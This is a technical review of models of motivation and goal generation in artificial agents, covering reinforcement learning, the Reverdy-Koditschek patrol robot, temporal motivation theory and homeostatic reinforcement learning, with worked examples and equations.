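# Dynamical-systems models of motivation and goal generation in artificial agents

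## Goals, rewards and systems that change over time

An artificial agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its motivation is whatever makes it steer towards some outcomes rather than others. In most agents, a designer specifies a fixed reward or goal, and the agent learns to achieve it. Researchers in robotics, machine learning, neuroscience and theoretical biology have also proposed agents whose motivation changes over time. Experience changes what these agents value, their values determine which goals they select or create, and pursuing those goals produces new experience.

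The proposals draw on two bodies of theory. Reinforcement learning covers how an agent learns from reward, and dynamical systems theory covers how linked quantities change over time. A small robot can illustrate both. It patrols between two gates, east and west, and runs on a battery, with a charger in a side room.

### The patrol robot as a learner

In reinforcement learning, time usually runs in steps. At each step the robot is in some *state*, a description of everything about the present that matters for what happens next: where the robot is, which gate it inspected last, whether its battery is high or low. It takes an *action*, such as driving to the west gate or to the charger. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After the action, the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. For example, the designer might set the reward at +1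 for inspecting the gate it did not inspect last, −3 for running the battery flat, and 0 for everything else.

Charging earns nothing under this scheme, so a rule that looked only at the next reward would give the robot no reason to charge. The learner maximises the *return* instead, the sum of all the rewards to come, with a *discount* on the later ones:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

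The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth. The *value function* V gives the return the robot can expect from each state if it keeps to its current policy. A state with a full battery has a high value because many inspections tend to follow it.

The robot has to estimate these values from its own trips. After each step it compares what it expected from the old state s with what it now expects, counting the reward it has just received and the discounted value of the new state s′. The gap is the *temporal-difference error* δ, and the robot moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards closing it:

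$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Suppose the current estimate is 2.0 for "east gate, battery low" and 5.0 for "at the charger, battery full". The robot drives from the gate to the charger and receives a reward of 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5.0 − 2.0 = 2.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for the low-battery state rises from 2.0 to 2.25. If the battery had died on the way and ended the run, the error would have been −3 − 2.0 = −5.0, and the estimate would have dropped to 1.5.

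As the estimates change, the policy changes too, because the robot comes to favour actions that lead to states with high estimates. The reward rule stays as the designer wrote it. Reinforcement learning has a working assumption, called the reward hypothesis, that maximising a numerical reward covers everything people mean by goals. Researchers dispute whether that includes motives that shift over time.

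### The same robot as a dynamical system

A dynamical system is a set of quantities, called *state variables*, and a rule that determines how fast each one changes based on the current values of all of them. Each possible combination of values is a point in the *state space*, and the system follows a path, or *trajectory*, through that space.

Reverdy and Koditschek (2017), in *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations*, built a patrol robot of this kind. It does not learn, and it patrols two gates at the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) of a plane. Besides its position x, it has a *motivation state* of three numbers that always add up to one: m₁ and m₂ for the two gates, and m_U for indecision. It also has an urgency for each gate, v₁ and v₂. Reverdy and Koditschek call these urgencies "values", but they measure how pressing a visit is now, not expected future reward. With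 only two gates, motivation can be simplified to a position on a single scale. *Multi-Agent Recurrent Rendezvous Using Drive-Based Motivation* (2021), which extends the model to several robots with two tasks each, uses a scale from −1 to 1, with one task at each end.

Position and urgency follow simple rules:

$$\dot{x} = -m_1(x - x_1^*) - m_2(x - x_2^*), \qquad \dot{v}_i = \lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_i^*\rVert^2 - v_i\right)$$

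A dot means "rate of change", and x₁* and x₂* are the positions of the gates. Each gate pulls the robot in proportion to its share of the motivation. The urgency of a gate follows half the squared distance to it, with a lag of about 1/λ. When the robot is at the east gate, that gate's urgency falls towards 0 while the west gate's rises towards 2.

The rule for motivation comes from models of honeybee swarms that are choosing a nest site. For the first gate, with u₁ = g·v₁ and g a gain that the designer sets, it reads

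$$\dot{m}_1 = u_1 m_U - \frac{m_1}{u_1} + u_1 m_1 m_U - \sigma m_1 m_2$$

The first term moves undecided motivation towards an urgent gate, and the second returns it to the undecided share when the gate loses its urgency. In the third, motivation already committed to a gate draws in more of the undecided share. The last term, with strength σ, lets motivation for one gate suppress motivation for the other. It corresponds to the bees' "stop signal", with which supporters of one site make supporters of another give up.

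The robot's behavior depends on the gain, g. When g is small, the robot drifts to the midpoint between the gates and stays there, equally motivated to visit both. Reverdy and Koditschek call this deadlock. It is an *attractor*, a state to which the system returns after a small disturbance, and the set of starting points that lead to it is its *basin*. When g is large, the robot instead settles into driving from gate to gate indefinitely. This patrol is also an attractor, called a *limit cycle*, which is an isolated repeating path. Here the cycle is stable, so nearby paths settle onto it. In simulation, the patrol's basin appeared large, and the robot resumed patrolling after substantial disturbances.

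Between the small gain and the large one, the system passes a *bifurcation*, a change in the number or stability of its resting states or cycles. This one is a Hopf bifurcation, in which a resting state loses its stability and a small cycle grows out of it. For σ = 8, and with urgencies that follow distance without lag, Reverdy and Koditschek calculated that it happens at 1/g ≈ 0.09175, a gain of about 10.9. Lag lets the robot patrol at lower gains. In one simulation with 1/λ = 0.3, it kept up its rounds at a gain of only 2.5. This seems to be because the urgency of the gate ahead persists after the approach and carries the robot past the midpoint, where an urgency without lag would already have weakened. With lag, however, the proof that a stable cycle exists depends on a conjecture that Reverdy and Koditschek checked numerically.

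*Hysteresis* is easiest to see if one holds the robot still and sets the urgencies by hand. With a strong stop signal, the motivation state has two resting states, one committed to each gate. If the robot is committed to the east gate and the urgency of the west gate rises slowly, the commitment flips only once the west gate's urgency exceeds the east gate's by some margin. Flipping it back requires the east gate's urgency to lead by a margin too, so the present state depends on history. Pais and colleagues found this effect in the honeybee model, and Reverdy and Koditschek adopted their analysis. Hysteresis is useful for a robot because switching at every tiny difference would make it go back and forth in the corridor.

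John, Sawyer and colleagues (2022), in *It's about time*, describe an animal's motivational states as a landscape of attractors. They argue that no basin should be too deep, because an animal that nothing can distract from its search for food will not survive the arrival of a predator. Their example of a bifurcation in this landscape is an animal with one salient goal, such as eating, that acquires a second, such as mating, when danger recedes. Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2022), in *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, put an attractor model of competing drives into a synthetic agent, which then moved about an open field much as a rodent does. John and colleagues caution that whether something is an attractor depends on the chosen equations and cannot be determined from the data alone.

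Reverdy and Koditschek's robot has no battery. Their general model allows any number of tasks, so recharging could be a third task, whose urgency depends on the missing charge instead of the distance. That urgency would be a *drive*, a pressure to act that grows as an internal variable moves away from its preferred level.

### Three distinctions

Writers on motivation often treat "intrinsic", "terminal" and "self-generated" as if they meant roughly the same thing. They answer different questions.

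*Intrinsic* and *extrinsic* describe what a reward depends on. The +1 for a gate is extrinsic because it rewards success at an outside task. A bonus for every camera image that the robot failed to predict is intrinsic because it depends on the robot's own observations and learning. Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that intrinsic does not mean internal. All of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, and even how rewarding it finds food, the standard extrinsic reward, varies with how full it is. By the same reasoning, a reward for charging is not intrinsic just because the battery is inside the robot.

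Singh and colleagues also reject the other shortcut, which equates intrinsic rewards with learned ones and would mean that an animal becomes curious because exploring has led to food. They cite evidence that children explore very soon after birth, and that exploration stays rewarding without being paired with food again, whereas learned rewards fade. They conclude that intrinsic rewards are present from the start of an agent's life, and that no sharp computational line separates them from extrinsic ones. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, also describe a spectrum, with the example of an amateur painter who paints for the sake of painting and still wants a beautiful picture.

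Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, call a reward extrinsic if it is a function of state and action alone, and intrinsic if its formula includes the policy itself. One intrinsic reward is −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, so less likely actions earn more. This definition of intrinsic reward is narrower than the usual one. It would class a fixed bonus for images with movement in them as extrinsic, because the bonus depends on the robot's own observations but not on its policy. The broader definition is more useful for comparing models because it includes rewards based on observations, learning or policy.

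*Terminal* and *instrumental* describe what a goal is for. The robot pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another. Reaching the charger is instrumental, and one can test this by asking whether anything would be left of the goal if charge no longer mattered to the patrol. In a learning robot the answer is "for a while". Molinaro and Collins describe how agents store value on subgoals that have led to success before, and a stored value outlives its reason until new errors wear it down. (A terminal *state* is something else, a state in which the run is over. Zero battery energy is an example in Moreno-Bote and colleagues.)

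A goal is *assigned* if a designer, trainer or user gave it to the agent, and *self-generated* if the agent produced it while running. Molinaro and Collins use "task" for an assigned activity and "goal" for a future state that the agent is motivated to bring about, so a person can be given a task while pursuing a goal of their own. How to tell assigned goals from self-generated ones in a machine is a harder question, which this report discusses later.

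Whether a goal or reward is intrinsic or instrumental does not determine whether it is assigned or self-generated. A designer who codes the bonus for unpredicted images before the robot first moves has assigned an intrinsic reward. An agent can also generate an instrumental goal itself. In an example from Moreno-Bote and colleagues, an animal becomes thirsty and picks one of two nearby wells. Nobody told it which to pick, and the well matters only for the water. Instrumental goals can also be assigned. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, which *Neural Networks With Motivation* compares with its own approach, a higher-level "manager" can set subgoals for the level below. Such a subgoal is assigned to the lower level but generated by the system as a whole, so whether it counts as self-generated depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent.

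### Once round the loop

Each version of the robot has only part of the loop. The learner revises its values but can never revise its reward. The dynamical robot's motivation changes all the time, but it learns nothing and never gains a goal beyond its original two. A robot that combined them would run the following loop.

A robot with a low battery drives to its charger, and its position and charge change over seconds or minutes. The trip yields a temporal-difference error, and the robot's value estimate for the low-battery state moves by a tenth of that error. The estimate changes slowly. If nothing else changed, the robot would need about seven such trips to close half of the original gap between the estimate and its target.

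Value then has to influence goals, and in the dynamical model it could do so through the gains. Reverdy and Koditschek suggest using unequal gains to make one task count for more than another. They set the gains by hand, but a learner could set them from its value estimates. The gains would then change gradually over many rounds, while the urgencies they multiply rise and fall within each round.

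Gains and urgencies together drive the motivation state, which determines the current goal. *Neural Networks With Motivation* contrasts this with goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the agent receives one static goal as an input. With motivation, the agent has several changing goals at once and chooses which to pursue. When the stop signal is strong, the motivation state stays near one commitment and then jumps abruptly, in much less time than the robot needs to cross the floor. The new mixture of pulls immediately changes the robot's velocity, and its movement leads to new experience.

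The reward function is the slowest quantity to change, and in standard reinforcement learning it stays fixed throughout the agent's life. Singh and colleagues vary it only between lifetimes. They search possible reward functions for the one whose learners do best on a separate measure of fitness. Molinaro and Collins go further in their account of people, in which the current goal determines what counts as a reward. The reward then raises the stored value of the goal, which makes the goal more likely to be chosen again. They concede that this makes the theory circular, but suggest that the circularity may be real and may help explain lasting interests, habits and compulsive drug-seeking. In dynamical terms, it is positive feedback, which can create a deep basin of attraction around a single goal.

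There are five main views of where motivation of this sort could come from. The first is that it tracks deadlines and needs. The second is that motives compete as a dynamical system, as they do in the patrol robot. The third is that goals grow out of learning. The fourth derives all drives and goals from one fixed objective, and the fifth holds that only a system that maintains itself has goals of its own. Their proponents disagree about whether one reward function can express changing motives, when a goal is the agent's own, why a learning agent's motivation is so hard to specify, and whether people can keep an agent's goals within acceptable bounds as those goals change.

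## The view that motivation tracks deadlines and needs

The first of the five views is that an agent's motivation changes because its circumstances do: a deadline gets closer, or its body runs short of something it needs. Temporal motivation theory, from research on people at work, covers deadlines. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, from computational neuroscience, covers bodily needs and turns them into a reward that an artificial agent can learn from.

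### Deadlines

Steel and König (2006), in *Integrating Theories of Motivation*, built temporal motivation theory out of four older ones. Work on discounting supplied the observation that people undervalue rewards that lie in the future. From expectancy theory they took the product of how likely an outcome seems and how good it would be. Prospect theory added that people judge gains and losses separately and weigh losses more heavily. Need theory added that an outcome matters more to someone who currently lacks what it provides. For a single possible gain, the result is

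$$\text{Utility} = \frac{E \times V}{Z + \Gamma\,(T - t)}$$

E is the *expectancy*, the person's perceived probability of the outcome. V is the satisfaction the person expects from it. Steel and König call this "value", but it is closer to the reward for reaching a goal than to the value function of reinforcement learning. T − t is the delay, and Γ is the person's sensitivity to delay, which is roughly their impulsiveness. The constant Z keeps the utility finite when the delay is zero. The full version adds up such terms over all possible gains and losses, with one Γ for gains and another for losses. *Examining Procrastination Across Multiple Goal Stages* gives a simpler form, EV/(1 + kD) in shorter notation, where k is impulsiveness and D is delay.

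Suppose a student has to write a report. She thinks she has an 80% chance of doing it well (E = 0.8), success is worth 10 to her, and k is 1 per day. Her alternative is an evening with friends, which is worth the full 0.9 because it is certain and immediate. Thirty days before the deadline, her motivation to write is 8/31, or about 0.26, so she goes out. A week before, it is 8/8 = 1, so she writes. The switch comes about 7.9 days before the deadline, where 8/(1 + D) = 0.9, even though she has learned nothing new and likes her friends as much as before.

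The date of the switch is weak evidence of its cause, because different causes can produce similar dates. The student would start about 3.4 days before the deadline if she were half as confident, and about 3.9 days before if she were instead twice as impulsive. Steel and König make the same point with three imaginary students who have an essay due on December 15. Anne starts on November 29. Betty and Colin both start on December 5, but Betty doubts her ability and cares less about grades, while Colin cares about grades more than Anne does and is the most impulsive of the three.

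Because the formula's discount curve is hyperbolic, an agent that uses it can reverse its preference between two rewards as they get closer. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 4 on a certain day or a reward of 8 three days later, again with k = 1. Ten days before the smaller reward, the two are worth 4/11 ≈ 0.36 and 8/14 ≈ 0.57, so the agent prefers the larger one. On the day of the smaller reward, they are worth 4 and 2, so it prefers the smaller one. The preference switches two days before the smaller reward. A standard reinforcement learner multiplies by γ for every step of delay, so the ratio between the two values stays constant and its preference never reverses. Steel and König prefer the hyperbola because it describes people better, but an agent that discounted this way would also share the human habit of making plans and then dropping them.

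The theory also explains how subgoals can increase motivation. Steel and König give the example of a project due in 90 days, where the work is more attractive than the available distractions only during the last 15 days. Splitting the project into three parts, each with its own deadline and worth 80% as much as the whole, makes the work more attractive than the distractions for a total of 30 days. Splitting it further would eventually reduce motivation, because the drop in each part's value would outweigh the benefit of a closer deadline.

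The evidence for the theory comes from people and is mostly indirect. Steel and König reanalysed two data sets on how often project teams talked about time, and found that the pace of work rose along a curve as the deadline approached. Exponential discounting would also produce such a curve, so the finding does not show that the curve is a hyperbola. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, recorded people's progress throughout a long real-world task, not just when they finished. Those who discounted future rewards more steeply also procrastinated more. This is a correlation, and *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Understanding Procrastination* considers another possible cause, that people postpone tasks because they misjudge their value.

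### An agent built on the formula

Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, proposes modeling AI agents on how people manage their goals, and considers temporal motivation theory a strong basis for choosing among goals. His agent would run many feedback loops at once, each comparing the current state with a desired one and acting to reduce the difference. The loops form a hierarchy, just as a person might text someone they met in order to make a friend, and want a friend in order to feel connected to others. The designer would specify only the top goals, several of which would conflict, and the agent would discover the lower ones by exploring.

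Muraven also criticizes the theory as "relatively static". The formula includes time only as a countdown. It takes expectancy, worth and impulsiveness as inputs but has no rule for how they change. He gives the example of a person who runs out of nails while building a shed. Buying nails becomes urgent, and if the shop is closed, painting the trim or answering e-mails becomes the priority. One could recalculate the formula after each event, but the new values would have to come from outside it. Muraven suggests adding models that keep updating the gap between the current state and the goal, along with the resources needed to close it.

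Muraven also proposes that the agent tire of its goals. To pursue one goal, an agent has to suppress the others, and this suppression would weaken the longer it lasts. The agent would then eventually switch goals even if its current one was pleasant and going well. Discounting alone would not cause this. Muraven leaves out the formal details, so it is hard to tell whether fatigue would produce a balanced agent or one that drops important work at a bad moment.

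Another missing input is the strength of the agent's needs. Steel and König acknowledge that predicting V precisely requires knowing the current strength of the relevant need, since food motivates a hungry person more than a full one. Homeostatic reinforcement learning has an equation for this effect.

### Reward as the fall in a drive

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull described a need as a deviation of the body from its best state, and a drive as what links the need to behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin (2011), in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, turned this idea into a definition of reward. The internal state H is a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as water, nutrients and body temperature. Each has a *set point* h*, its preferred level. The drive D is a distance from the set points, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

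$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^m\Big)^{1/n}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The exponents m and n determine the shape of the drive. If both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance. If m = 2 and n = 1, it is the sum of the squared deficits, which simplifies the arithmetic.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, and its drive is the sum of the squared deficits, 9 + 1 = 10. One unit of water lowers the drive to 4 + 1 = 5, for a reward of 5. One unit of food lowers it to 9 + 0 = 9, for a reward of 1, so the animal should drink. A second unit of water brings a reward of 3 and leaves the animal 1 unit short of each, so food and water are then equally rewarding. If it kept drinking without eating, the third unit would bring a reward of 1 and the fourth a reward of −1, because it would then have too much water. The animal's priorities change as it drinks,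 although the reward function stays the same.

A homeostatic robot would receive a reward directly for recharging, unlike the patrol robot that learns from a fixed reward. If the reward were the reduction in the squared deficit from full charge, refilling from 20% would earn 0.64, and refilling from 90% would earn 0.01.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review what follows from the shape of the drive. One consequence is that the animal should be cautious. When it is 3 units short of water, getting one unit for certain gives a reward of 5, while a coin toss between nothing and two units gives 0 or 8, an average of 4. Losses also weigh more than gains, because losing one unit raises the drive by 7 while gaining one lowers it by 5. Steel and König had to take this asymmetry from prospect theory, but here it follows from the curve of the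 drive.

The match with prospect theory is only partial, though. The homeostatic animal prefers a certain loss of one unit (−7) to a coin toss between losing nothing and losing two (−8 on average). In prospect theory, the curve for losses bends the other way, which favours the gamble.

A large deficit in one need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Under the straight-line distance, a unit of water gives the animal a reward of about 0.93 when its food deficit is 1, but only about 0.53 when its food deficit is 4. The sum of squares has no such effect, because each need contributes to it separately. Yoshida and colleagues obtain all of these effects together by choosing m > n > 1.

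The agent's state now combines its internal variables with its surroundings, and the agent can learn what to do in each state with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It doesn't need a model of its own body or of where the water is.

### Why the agent has to discount

Keramati and Gutkin claim that, with this reward, collecting as much reward as possible and keeping the body stable are the same objective. Discounting makes this true. For a drive that stays within bounds, multiply each reward by γᵗ and add them up:

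$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 + \gamma\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1} - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1} = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

Every drive level after the first appears twice in the total, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next, and the two appearances differ by a factor of γ. The agent cannot control the starting drive D₀, so it maximises the total by minimising the discounted sum of all later drives.

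Without discounting, the two appearances of each intermediate drive value cancel exactly, so the total after n steps is D₀ − Dₙ and depends only on the first and last values. Suppose a drive falls from 10 to 0 in one step, after staying at 10 for a step, or after first rising to 12. Without discounting, each path earns 10. At γ = 0.9, they earn 10, 9 and 8.8. An agent that did not discount would have no reason to relieve its thirst today rather than next week, as long as it eventually did so.

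The reward for a single step can be rearranged in a similar way:

$$D_t - D_{t+1} = (D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}) - (1-\gamma)D_{t+1}$$

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping, a bonus that can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Yoshida and colleagues note this connection. The rest of the reward is a small penalty at every step for any remaining deficit. The reward for relieving a need, which seems central to the theory, therefore mainly helps the agent learn, while the penalty for being in need determines what it should do.

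The result does not depend on dividing time into steps. Yoshida and colleagues list an extension of the theory to continuous time and space by Laurençon and colleagues (2024). If the reward arrives at the rate at which the drive falls, and the agent discounts at a rate ρ, integration by parts gives the counterpart of the sum above:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\left(-\frac{dD}{dt}\right)dt = D(0) - \rho\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t} D(t)\,dt$$

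### What the theory explains in animals

Because the agent minimises future deviations as well as present ones, it can act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, simulated an animal that hears a bell shortly before something cools it down. At first its temperature drops below the set point, about 35.5 degrees, on every trial. Without anyone rewarding it for shivering, it then learns to shiver when it hears the bell, which raises its temperature by the amount that best offsets the coming cold. Biologists call this anticipatory regulation *allostasis*, and some explain it by a set point that moves. In the simulation, the set point stays fixed and the animal learns to anticipate the cold.

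The same reasoning allows drive to rise temporarily if this lowers the discounted sum of later drives. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which the body moves away from its normal temperature for a while because this helps it fight an infection.

There is also neural evidence. Yoshida and colleagues cite experiments in which dopamine signals vary with hunger, thirst and salt balance as the theory requires. Many neuroscientists interpret these signals as prediction errors about reward. In one experiment, Grove and colleagues separated the taste of a fluid from its later effect on the body, and found that mice can learn to prefer fluids that rehydrate them. This finding is relevant to a gap in the original equations. Water takes time to reach the blood, so the drive should not fall at the moment of drinking. Later versions assume that taste predicts the effect, and that the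 animal receives its reward based on that prediction.

Researchers, including Keramati and Gutkin, have also used the theory to model salt appetite, escalating cocaine use, and the loss of pleasure in eating that comes with some forms of depression. These successes deserve some caution because the modeller chooses the exponents and internal variables, most of the behaviour was known beforehand, and Gutkin co-wrote both the theory and the review. Some newer findings are harder to explain. For example, hunger changes how animals treat their young and whether they help others, and Yoshida and colleagues only speculate that their framework could cover this.

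### Artificial agents with needs

In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues gave a simulated agent three internal variables: nutrition, stamina and restlessness. Each drifted at its own rate and jumped whenever the agent completed a behaviour that affected it, such as eating or resting. If nutrition or stamina left its viable range, the agent stopped functioning. The agent wandered until it found objects it could use, and learned sequences of behaviour that brought it from random internal states back to satisfaction. Cos and colleagues compared different ways of turning a bodily effect into a reward. The choice strongly affected how well the agent adapted to its environment and how stable its physiology remained.

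More recent agents combine homeostatic rewards with deep learning, using large neural networks to estimate values and choose actions. Yoshida and colleagues describe agents that learn from camera images and control their movements continuously. They also describe one study on a physical robot. In simulation, coordinated whole-body movement appeared as a side effect of the agents' need to reach food. Dulberg and colleagues gave each need a separate learner and report that this helped their agents in complex environments.

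Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, combined a need with a deadline. Four simulated agents searched a grid of 24 by 36 cells for a hidden radio beacon. Each had a motivational signal M, computed from its battery and from the time it had spent on the mission:

$$M = 0.4\,(1 - \text{battery fraction}) + 0.4\,(\text{fraction of mission time used})$$

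At every step the agent's reward fell by 0.6 × M. This penalizes need rather than rewarding relief, so it resembles the ongoing penalty in the discounting identity. Shan and colleagues set the weights by trial and error. On average over 40 simulations, agents with the signal needed fewer steps to succeed under every learning method tested. In the example runs shown, agents without it explored for longer, but after 1,200 training episodes both kinds took direct routes to the target.

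It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from need. The same signal also made the agents' choices less random as it rose, which could speed up the search by itself. In this experiment, M functions more like time pressure than hunger. The agents could move or hover but not recharge, so they could slow the growth of M but never reverse it. Their learned values depended only on their position, so they could not learn one route for a full battery and another for a low one.

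### Coupling two agents' needs

A homeostatic agent has no reason to reduce another agent's deficits. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests what would lead it to do so. In the simplest environment, one agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 per step. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the Partner's. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

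Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor, with 20 runs each. One knew and cared only about its own energy. Another could also observe the Partner's. In a further version the Possessor could not observe the Partner's energy, but its drive included the Partner's at half weight:

$$D = D_{\text{Possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{Partner}}$$

The last version had both the observation and the coupling. Only the two coupled versions learned to share and kept both agents alive. With coupling alone, the Possessor passed food often and indiscriminately, but once observation was added, it learned to pass food when the Partner was low on energy.

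Observation alone predictably failed here. Yoshida and Man show from the transition probabilities that eating is always best for a Possessor that regulates only itself, whatever it knows. A later environment is more informative because each agent could benefit from a partner that helps. Both agents move around a field, and either can have an accident that leaves it immobile until the other feeds it. Even so, helping appeared only when the agents' drives were coupled.

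In a further test, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy. The same rule converted each agent's energy into an outward "expression" of five numbers. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same method to the Partner's expressions. The agents lived on a strip of five cells, with the food at one end and the Partner at the other. Energy fell by 0.003 per step, so a Partner that started at the set point and never ate would last about 333 steps. The results are below, with 95% confidence intervals.

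| What the Possessor had | Steps survived, trained reading | Steps survived, untrained reading |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 342 ± 36 to 356 ± 29 | 295 ± 26 to 368 ± 31 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,625 ± 499 to 2,812 ± 368 | 1,125 ± 802 to 1,182 ± 791 |

The ranges cover two ways of presenting the Partner's expression to the Possessor. Coupling has a large effect, but the benefit of adding observation to it is uncertain because the intervals overlap. Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained reading of the Partner's expression to help, and they leave the reason open.

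### Where the set points come from

Yoshida and colleagues say homeostatic agents can learn "without relying on an externally defined reward system outside the agent's body". But someone has to define the body, and in Yoshida and Man's experiments the designers chose the preferred energy level, the range in which the agents survive, and the weight of 0.5 on the Partner's drive. If the complaint about ordinary reinforcement learning is that the designer writes the reward, the same complaint seems to apply when the designer writes the set points.

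Yoshida and Man reply that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because the agent's ability to function depends on them. An agent with too little energy is less able to get more. This argument works well for animals, because evolution has tied their set points to survival. Hulme and colleagues argue that the shape of the drive matches curves of survival probability, which would give modellers a principled way to choose it. The argument also works to some extent for a physical robot, since a flat battery stops it regardless of the designer's choices. It works much less well in simulation, where an episode ends at an energy of −1 only because the designer wrote that rule.

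Set points might also change with experience. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people set themselves financial targets, which then act as set points for money. This would bring the theory closer to describing an agent that creates its own goals. However, the drive equation takes the set points as given, so explaining how a person arrives at the target would require a separate theory.

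The objection therefore holds against the claim that these agents have no assigned motivation. But the approach still has a more modest advantage, which is that the designer specifies a few needs and the agent works out the behaviour, including behaviour the designer may not have thought of, such as shivering at a bell. Muraven wants the same division of labour between top-level goals and the goals below them.

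### Animals with nothing to fix

When a homeostatic agent is at its set point, its drive is zero and any change to its body increases the drive, so no action can bring immediate reward. Real animals explore anyway. Singh and colleagues' evidence that exploration stays rewarding without being paired with food counts against deriving it from hunger. So do the classic maze experiments that Shan and colleagues cite, in which rats that were not hungry wandered through a maze and ran quickly to the goal once they had a motive. They had evidently learned the layout before they needed it.

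On this view, future needs probably account for some exploration. An animal that is full now will be hungry later, so an agent that looks ahead has a reason to know where the food is. That reason is weak when food is plentiful and the need is far off, because discounting shrinks the benefit. The learning rule also does not produce exploration automatically. An agent that has never visited a place has no estimate of what it could gain by looking there, unless the designer adds some randomness or a bonus for novelty. Yoshida and colleagues accept this and recommend combining homeostatic rewards with intrinsic rewards for exploration.

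Cos and colleagues' restlessness variable is another way to avoid the problem, since it makes agitation itself a deviation that the agent has to correct. One could add similar variables for curiosity, play or company. A need for company has some biological support, since Liu and colleagues (2025) have identified a circuit in the hypothalamus that seems to regulate social contact much as other circuits regulate thirst. Without such independent evidence, positing a new need only redescribes the behaviour that the need is supposed to explain.

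## The view that motives compete as a dynamical system

A homeostatic agent combines its needs into a single drive and learns which behaviour lowers it. Another family of models gives each motive its own variable, and these variables compete. The equations for this competition also determine when the agent commits, how long it persists and when it switches. The most thoroughly analysed agent of this kind is a robot that patrols two gates.

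### The patrol robot's equations

Reverdy and Koditschek wrote their model for any number of tasks. Each task i has a function φᵢ(x), which is zero at the task's goal and grows with distance from it. The robot moves in a mixture of the directions in which these functions fall fastest, weighted by its motivation, and the urgency of each task follows its φᵢ with a lag. The motivation equation is the same as with two gates, except that the stop signal comes from all rival tasks together:

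$$\dot{m}_i = u_i m_U - \frac{m_i}{u_i} + u_i m_i m_U - \sigma m_i(1 - m_i - m_U), \qquad u_i = g\,v_i$$

Seeley and colleagues derived the model's terms from the behaviour of individual scout bees. Scouts make a *commitment* (uᵢm_U) to a good site sooner, and their *abandonment* (mᵢ/uᵢ) of it happens later. *Recruitment* (uᵢmᵢm_U) requires both dancing scouts and undecided scouts to watch them, so its term multiplies mᵢ by m_U. Supporters of rival sites deliver the *stop signal* by physically interfering with a dancing scout.

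In the robot model, mᵢ is a share of a single robot's motivation, and uᵢ, the *scaled urgency*, replaces the quality of a site. Reverdy and Koditschek suggest that the four processes could represent interactions between neurons, though the mathematics does not depend on this.

In the two-gate case, both urgencies settle at 0.5 when the robot is at the midpoint. When it reaches a gate, that gate's urgency falls towards 0, so the abandonment rate 1/uᵢ grows without limit and the robot cannot stay committed for long.

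Reverdy and Koditschek compare this urgency to a drive. But unlike hunger, which grows while an animal hesitates, the robot's urgencies depend on where it is, not on how long a gate has gone without a visit. A robot stuck at the midpoint therefore has urgencies of 0.5 for as long as it stays there.

### When indecision is stable

To see what the motivation equation does by itself, suppose someone fixes both scaled urgencies at the same number u. Subtracting the equation for gate 2 from the one for gate 1 leaves

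$$\frac{d}{dt}(m_1 - m_2) = \left(u\,m_U - \frac{1}{u}\right)(m_1 - m_2)$$

The commitment and stop-signal terms are the same for both gates, so they cancel in the difference between the two gates' equations. A small lead for one gate therefore grows only if recruitment outpaces abandonment, which requires an undecided share m_U greater than 1/u². The stop signal breaks deadlock indirectly, by returning motivation from both gates to the undecided pool, from which the leading gate then recruits more than the other.

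Setting m_U = 1/u² in the equation for a balanced robot gives the stop signal at which deadlock loses its stability:

$$\sigma_c = \frac{4u^3}{(u^2 - 1)^2} \qquad (u > 1)$$

At scaled urgencies of 1 or less, no stop signal is strong enough. With σ = 8, the two cases below fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

| | u = 1.5 | u = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical stop signal | 8.64 | 0.87 |
| Undecided share in deadlock | 43% | 20% |
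| Undecided share needed for a lead to grow | 44% | 4% |
| Growth rate of a small lead | −0.02 | +0.78 |

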